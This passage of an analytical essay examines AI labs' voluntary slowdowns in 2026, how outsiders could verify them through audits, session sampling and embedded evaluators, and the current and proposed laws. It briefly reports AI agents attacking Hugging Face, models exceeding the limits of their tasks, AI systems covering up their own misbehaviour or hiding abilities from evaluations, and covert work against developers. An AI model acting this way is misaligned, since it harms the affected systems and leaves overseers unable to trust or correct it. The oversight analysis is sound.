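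A lab that slows down may also avoid an incident that would have forced it to stop. OpenAI's breaches interrupted its most advanced training for up to about 50 days in 2026, while Anthropic's planned delay is at least 42 days. If that delay were certain to prevent a similar interruption, Anthropic would gain about a week. If it lowered the chance of one by 30 percentage points, it would save 15 days on average, well short of the 42 days lost. Avoiding interruptions therefore makes up for only part of a voluntary delay, and the rest of the benefit has to come from avoiding lawsuits, lost customers and regulation, which are harder to estimate.

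Together, these benefits may well exceed the threshold in the two-lab example if a lab delays by a few weeks, but probably not if it slows down for a year. A lab gets most of the benefit to its reputation when it announces a delay, but loses more customers with every month it falls behind.

### Mythos, held back for four months

The most expensive restraint Anthropic claims is limiting access to its Mythos models. It had the first in February 2026 but did not make models of that class generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only selected partners could use them, mainly to find and fix security flaws. Amodei says releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational", and that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

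If his account is right, this was a commercial sacrifice. It also lasted almost three times as long as the pretraining delay. Anthropic could bear it, though. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which includes most of the period, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Its lead probably helped, because customers who couldn't get Mythos had no better model to switch to.

The episode is weaker as an example of pacing, because Anthropic's own staff could already use the model. It shows that a lab will give up sales for safety, but provides much less evidence about whether a lab will give up research.

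Anthropic had done something similar before. Amodei said in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company could have released a chatbot shortly before ChatGPT but waited, partly because it did not want to start a race. He said waiting had "real commercial consequences" but set the company's culture. OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. The two-lab example fits this case with little adjustment.

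### The "race to the top"

Amodei thinks a careful lab can change what its rivals do by showing that it is possible to build AI responsibly, which raises the standard for everyone. He calls this strategy the "race to the top" and argues that it works far better if the lab is at the frontier.

His main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Something similar can happen with customers and the media. In the two-lab example, this corresponds to researchers leaving the faster lab, so that continuing hurts the rival too.

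There is some evidence that when one lab commits to a safety measure, others follow. According to Amodei, other companies adopted policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy within months. In September 2026, just after Anthropic committed to admitting independent evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Mowshowitz replies on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence to stay at the frontier and influence others. This encourages its rivals both to adopt better practices and to build superintelligence sooner. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because the best practices Anthropic offers are still "woefully inadequate". He also argues that a lab can set an example from second or joint first place, and he reads Amodei as admitting this. If he is right, a lab could give up some of its lead and still influence others.

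He likes the recruiting story but notes that candidates who want a job at Anthropic know which values to mention, so other companies may get an exaggerated idea of how much a given practice matters to recruits. This would still push those companies in the right direction, but the effect might not last once they noticed the exaggeration.

The examples also weaken the argument for pacing, because a company can publish a policy or let evaluators in without delaying the training of its next model. The part of Anthropic's policy that could have stopped training was the pledge to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that the pledge made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The race to the top had spread the policy to rivals, but it had not restrained them enough for Anthropic to keep the pledge, which was the policy's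 most demanding part.

A better test of Amodei's theory is whether anyone copies the six-week delay or the 14-day wait. Both are recent, and six weeks is short enough for a rival to match.

### What the rivals did

Most of the leading labs have endorsed pacing in principle. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is not on that list, though some of Meta's staff signed the July letter.

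Their companies' conduct is less encouraging. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, ending with Gemini 4 Neon, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents, a market in which Anthropic earns much of its money. Neon arrived in the month when Anthropic was due to start its next model. Google had presumably trained Neon before it knew of Anthropic's delay, so the release doesn't show that Google exploited the delay, but Google didn't hold the model back either.

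Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development Amodei wants to slow. Ramos's *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* reports that Hassabis had stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to work on broader questions such as AI governance, so his endorsement may carry less weight than it seems to.

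Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026). His company, SpaceXAI, both competes with Anthropic and rents it chips. It can support a slowdown by Anthropic because, if Anthropic trained less but paid the same rent, SpaceXAI would lose no rental income and would gain time to catch up.

Anthropic behaved in much the same way when it was the rival. Axios reports that days before OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic continued its work after OpenAI stopped some of its own. It had a respectable reason, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, but a lab can usually find a reason why a rival's problem doesn't apply to it.

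Critics of Anthropic offer another explanation for its restraint. Il Foglio argues that a company gains from limiting itself only if the state then imposes the same limits on its competitors, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that such rules would hurt new companies most, because they have less money to comply. In the two-lab example, a law that made both labs slow down would raise Anthropic's result from −1 to 1, and Anthropic would gain more if the law also kept out smaller competitors.

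The critics' explanation fits the November essay, in which Amodei combined a short delay with proposals for a much longer legal one. It fits Anthropic's handling of Mythos less well, because the company had held that model back for months before it called for the industry to pace itself. The motive also matters less than the critics suggest. A lab that slows down in the hope of favourable regulation has still slowed down, although it may speed up again once the regulation looks unlikely. In September the Trump administration opposed a slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury's answer that "the Chinese won't pause".

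### Which restraints go first

A lab under pressure will probably first drop restraints that are expensive, noticeable to customers and open-ended. The table compares Anthropic's recent measures with two more demanding ones.

| Restraint | Cost at present | Do customers notice? | Fixed end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before a new model helps with research | Very small | No | Yes |
| Pretraining delayed from November to January | Moderate | Only if the next model comes late | Yes, unless Anthropic extends it |
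| Less compute for research and more for customers | Small at first, then growing | As better service, then as weaker models | No |
| No general release of new frontier models | Lost sales | Yes | No |
| No further scaling until safety is good enough | Possibly very large | Yes, once rivals are ahead | No |

Anthropic has already given up its promise of the last kind. The 14-day wait is likely to last longest, because it costs almost nothing and no customer will ask about it. A lab can also keep moving compute to customers for a while, since doing so earns money. The pressure comes later, when customers prefer other labs' models.

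Customers can give a lab reason to slow down. OpenAI's cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra release was costly and visible, and Altman signalled that the company would not go ahead with its stock-market listing while safety risks were growing. A model that exceeds the limits of its tasks endangers the businesses that use it, so OpenAI might have lost more customers by selling Astra than by cancelling it. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raise the question of whether AI companies can grow at all. Commercial pressure supports restraint when customers would suffer from the problem. It gives much less support when the danger is to everyone else or comes from a model that only the lab uses.

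Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. Anthropic said at the Opus 5.5 release that its call for a slower pace concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, not present ones. The releases are consistent with that position, but the restraint doesn't yet apply to the products that earn Anthropic's revenue.

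The hold on general releases that Anthropic announced on 30 November could change that. It will last until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse, and Amodei has already called the resulting delays "costly", according to Scripps News. For the first few weeks, Anthropic has new models to sell, so the hold costs it little. If Google or OpenAI offers something clearly better and a large customer without a long contract starts to leave, the hold is probably the first measure Anthropic will shorten.

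## Who can tell whether a lever has been pulled

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule for its pretraining run or will see the run begin, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day wait has the same weakness. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety work, but he doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days or logs which jobs used the new model.

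Rival labs, like the public, need to know whether a lab has slowed down, because a lab may be willing to slow down only if others do. Fortune (2026) reports that the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules at the same time.

### The records that would settle it

A lab already keeps most of the records an inspector would need, because it has to schedule every job on its chips. It can disclose some of them safely. For example, The Indian Express reported that METR published the months in which three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training.

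The original start date of a postponed run is harder to establish than the actual one. A lab could file its training schedule with an auditor every quarter, before it decides on any delay. But it might fill the schedule with early dates it never expected to meet, so the auditor would also have to check whether the lab had reserved chips, prepared data and assigned staff.

To verify a compute cap, an auditor needs records of what every chip is used for. In August, an auditor who saw only the log of RL on Astra would have seen a steep cut at OpenAI, although most of the freed chips went to RL on other models. Cloud providers can confirm how many chips a lab rents, but usually not what it does with them. AI Futures Project wants auditors to work like privileged employees so they can check whether "customer" compute really serves customers.

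To verify a limit on internal use, an auditor has to look at what people and agents did with the model and decide whether it was AI research. AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some trial and error. Nobody could read every session, but a random sample would reveal a lot. If 1% of sessions broke the rule, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

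Reviewing 300 sessions at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. A random sample would probably miss one huge forbidden job among a million small ones, so the auditor should also sample sessions with probability proportional to the compute they used. The logs also have to be complete. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, and recommended that companies protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

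To check whether a lab has followed an evaluation gate, people need the test results and the rule as it stood before the test. Even then, they can disagree about the outcome. Ajeya Cotra compared METR's report on Anthropic with the company's policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi. She could make that comparison only because Anthropic had published the threshold.

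| Lever | Record that would prove it | What the record leaves open | Who could inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less compute and fewer staff | Chip-hours and headcount for every project | Whether "safety" projects also advance capabilities | Auditors with access to all the accounts |
| Later training runs | A dated plan and the logged start of the run | Whether the lab could have started on the earlier date | Embedded evaluators, or staff who worked on the run |
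| Older models for research | Logs of every job that used the new model | Unlogged use and work with mixed purposes | Evaluators who can open individual sessions |
| Evaluation gates | Test results, the rule and the date of the decision | Whether the model hid an ability, or the safeguards suffice | Outside testers with access to unreleased models |

### Boards, officers and employees

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures up to and including halting a model's release, under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. The power to halt applies to releases, so it hardly slows research. Zico Kolter, who chaired the committee, told the Associated Press the following month that it could request delays, but he declined to say whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't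 tell whether the committee intervenes often or never.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a less direct power. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, elect some of its directors, and Anthropic designed the trust to choose a majority of the board eventually. The trust's appointments include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. These directors might overrule the chief executive, but choosing them is a slow way to enforce a two-week wait.

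Directors can also dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had not presented the dismissal as a decision about the pace of research, but a board that wanted to stop a training run against the wishes of staff and investors could meet the same resistance.

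A named officer could act much faster. AI Futures Project suggests putting one person in charge of responding to signs of misaligned behaviour, with the authority to withdraw a model from internal use. That person might have stopped OpenAI's September run sooner. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee its policy, and Jared Kaplan took the post in 2024. He is also a co-founder who defended dropping the pause pledge, so he knows the company well but is hardly independent.

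Ordinary employees may be a better check on some levers than any committee. A lab could not easily pretend to have postponed a large pretraining run, because so many people work on one. A few researchers could much more easily hide that they had used a new model before a waiting period ended. AI Futures Project thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify compute shares, provided the government harshly penalized cheating.

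In 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's employment agreements discouraged people from reporting concerns to the authorities. California has since required large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of its AI law. The protection is for staff who assess or manage safety risks, so an engineer who knows when a training run really started may not qualify.

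Staff also have reason to be careful. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. He thinks this could deter others even if the firings were justified.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with access close to that of an employee. In September 2026 Amodei asked every frontier lab to admit them permanently, so that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. Under the plan, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would also report incidents and help assess training methods as well as finished models.

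In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Staff may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

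On these terms, METR should be able to verify most of what Anthropic has promised. The researchers arrived more than six weeks before the company announced its delay, so they could compare the claimed November date with documents written at the time. They could also watch for the January start and sample jobs from each 14-day wait. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's study of research speed, but McCandlish says that study was separate from this arrangement. The new redaction rules look better, but they will matter most when METR finds something Anthropic would rather not publish.

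Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company, because large banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He is probably right about a full audit, but confirming a start date or reading 300 sessions is a far smaller job than deciding whether a model is safe.

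METR was the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access in October. At the lowest, organisations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Anthropic has also named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic's own legislative proposal from June would, according to The Decoder, require at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, and Accenture would not qualify.

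OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside groups, which Zvi describes in detail:

- Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, a narrower task than the one it had proposed.
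- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of the company's alignment tests. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

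Zvi calls the work valuable but says it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. All three fired researchers agree. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was happening when Altman had already promised access publicly. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is the check most relevant to pacing. METR might incidentally learn the true dates of the largest RL run from its saved checkpoints.

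### Risk reports and statements to investors

Published risk reports reach more people than an evaluator's private findings, but the lab chooses what goes into them. Anthropic's August 2026 report, which covered February to July, disclosed that one of the company's classifiers had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of such reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose.

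Outside review makes these reports much more useful. METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research, using answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It concluded that the report's evidence did not adequately support the claim that the catastrophic risk was very low, but it accepted the claim because of evidence that had appeared since. Someone who read only the public report could not have known how much the claim depended on that later evidence.

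METR has also tried assessing several companies together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR says they redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than reviews of one model at the time of its release. Company-wide assessments are also much more promising for verifying pacing, since a lab can pull most of the levers without releasing anything. A report every six months comes too late to enforce a 14-day wait, but it could still discourage cheating if the lab had to publish the dates and an auditor's findings.

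A statement to investors is riskier for a company than a risk report or an essay. Under US securities law, a company can be liable for a material falsehood in the prospectus for a new share issue even if it did not mean to mislead. For later statements, such as Amodei's November essay, investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness. For this reason, Tech Trenches, which is otherwise very critical of Anthropic, accepts that the company did move something. But the passage it quotes from the prospectus commits Anthropic to little, because it gives neither the original date nor the new one.

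This check is also better at catching hidden delays than falsely claimed ones. Investors sue over losses, which a lab could easily cause by concealing a long delay. But a lab that claimed to have paused while secretly training would have a better model to sell, so its investors would lose money mainly if the deception came out.

### Opening internal models to rivals

A more radical idea, called internal model transparency, would require a lab to offer each model to researchers at competing labs as soon as its own staff could use it. The aim is to make automating AI research less profitable.

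Suppose Anthropic leads in coding and Google DeepMind leads in scientific research. Anthropic could normally use its coding model to build a better science model and overtake Google DeepMind. If Google DeepMind had access to the same coding model and had better scientific data, it could build the better model itself. Each lab would then have less reason to spend heavily on models that speed up research, since its rivals would share the benefit.

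The proposal would also give outsiders a record of internal deployment, because rivals would know when each model became available. Inspectors would only have to check that the lab offered rivals the same version it used itself, and at a reasonable price. They would not have to monitor data centres or read researchers' work.

But sharing models could easily speed up frontier progress at first, since labs that had fallen behind would get the leader's best research tool. It would also give more people access to models with dangerous hacking abilities. Labs would still have an incentive to build strong coding models, because customers pay a great deal for them. If only one lab shared its models and waited 14 days before using them for capabilities work, its rivals could use them for that work two weeks before it did.

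### What the law requires now

California, New York, Illinois and the EU mostly require labs to disclose their safety practices, and only some of these duties cover training or internal use of models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months. The law forbids materially false statements about these risks, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

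New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic helped to pass.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to creating an official record of training plans. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, which it may know before training ends. The notification would not reveal that the training had been delayed from an earlier date. The Act's main duties also concern models offered on the European market, so a model that a lab keeps for its own research may fall outside them. Under the Act's code of practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. Apollo Research (2026)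 argues that without deeper access, governments and evaluators may soon struggle to verify companies' claims about loss of control, which would undermine the European, Californian and New York rules.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies to use independent external auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI presents its November agreements with the four evaluators as fulfilling the accord, which sets a lower standard than Altman's earlier pledge. The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an investigation of the industry. It can demand internal documents, so it may eventually learn more than evaluators who depend on a company's consent.

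### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law on companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News describes the principles in detail, and all five would apply to what happens inside the lab.

| Principle | What it would mean for training or internal use |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Required when a lab starts training a new frontier model and when it starts using one internally |
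| Testing and audits | Authorities could stop training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent people with near-employee access would check safety practices |
| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve its successor, with extensions at the agency's discretion |
| Standards that rise with capability | Authorities could block training or deployment if safeguards did not match the model's abilities |

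Amodei's proposed speed limit goes further than his June proposal, which would have let the government block a model's deployment. It also differs sharply from a draft bill Anthropic was promoting in Washington, which leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, that draft allowed only the Commerce Department to ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic soon said it would revise the part about state law. Amodei now wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the federal law. But he named no bill text, sponsor or committee for the speed limit.

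He wants a law mainly because voluntary measures do not bind companies that refuse to adopt them. He thinks only legislation can ensure widespread compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Some forms of coordination between competitors are also legally difficult without government support.

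Critics suspected Anthropic of a commercial motive well before the essay. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed and thought Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark sincerely believed their warnings. The objection that such rules hurt smaller companies most is better because it does not depend on anyone's sincerity. Tech Trenches applies this objection to the government tests, the resident evaluators and the long wait.

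That is a fair objection to the audits, which may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. It applies less to the waiting period, which covers models with substantially improved frontier capabilities and so would restrict the leading labs most and could help a smaller one catch up. A law can also favour incumbents by removing stricter state rules while leaving its own demands vague. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's legislative proposal described how it would override state law in far more detail than it described the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors its system would need.

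AI Futures Project expects companies to lobby those assessors to accept that their models are safe, and doubts that an institution able to resist would be easy to build. thezvi worries that an unwilling company could game a compulsory risk report, and points to the separate compliance document that Anthropic wrote for California's law. Anthropic's June proposal includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one. Even weak assessors could enforce the waiting period more easily than the other principles, because they can check whether a model has been used for capabilities work in its first 60 days without deciding whether the model is safe.
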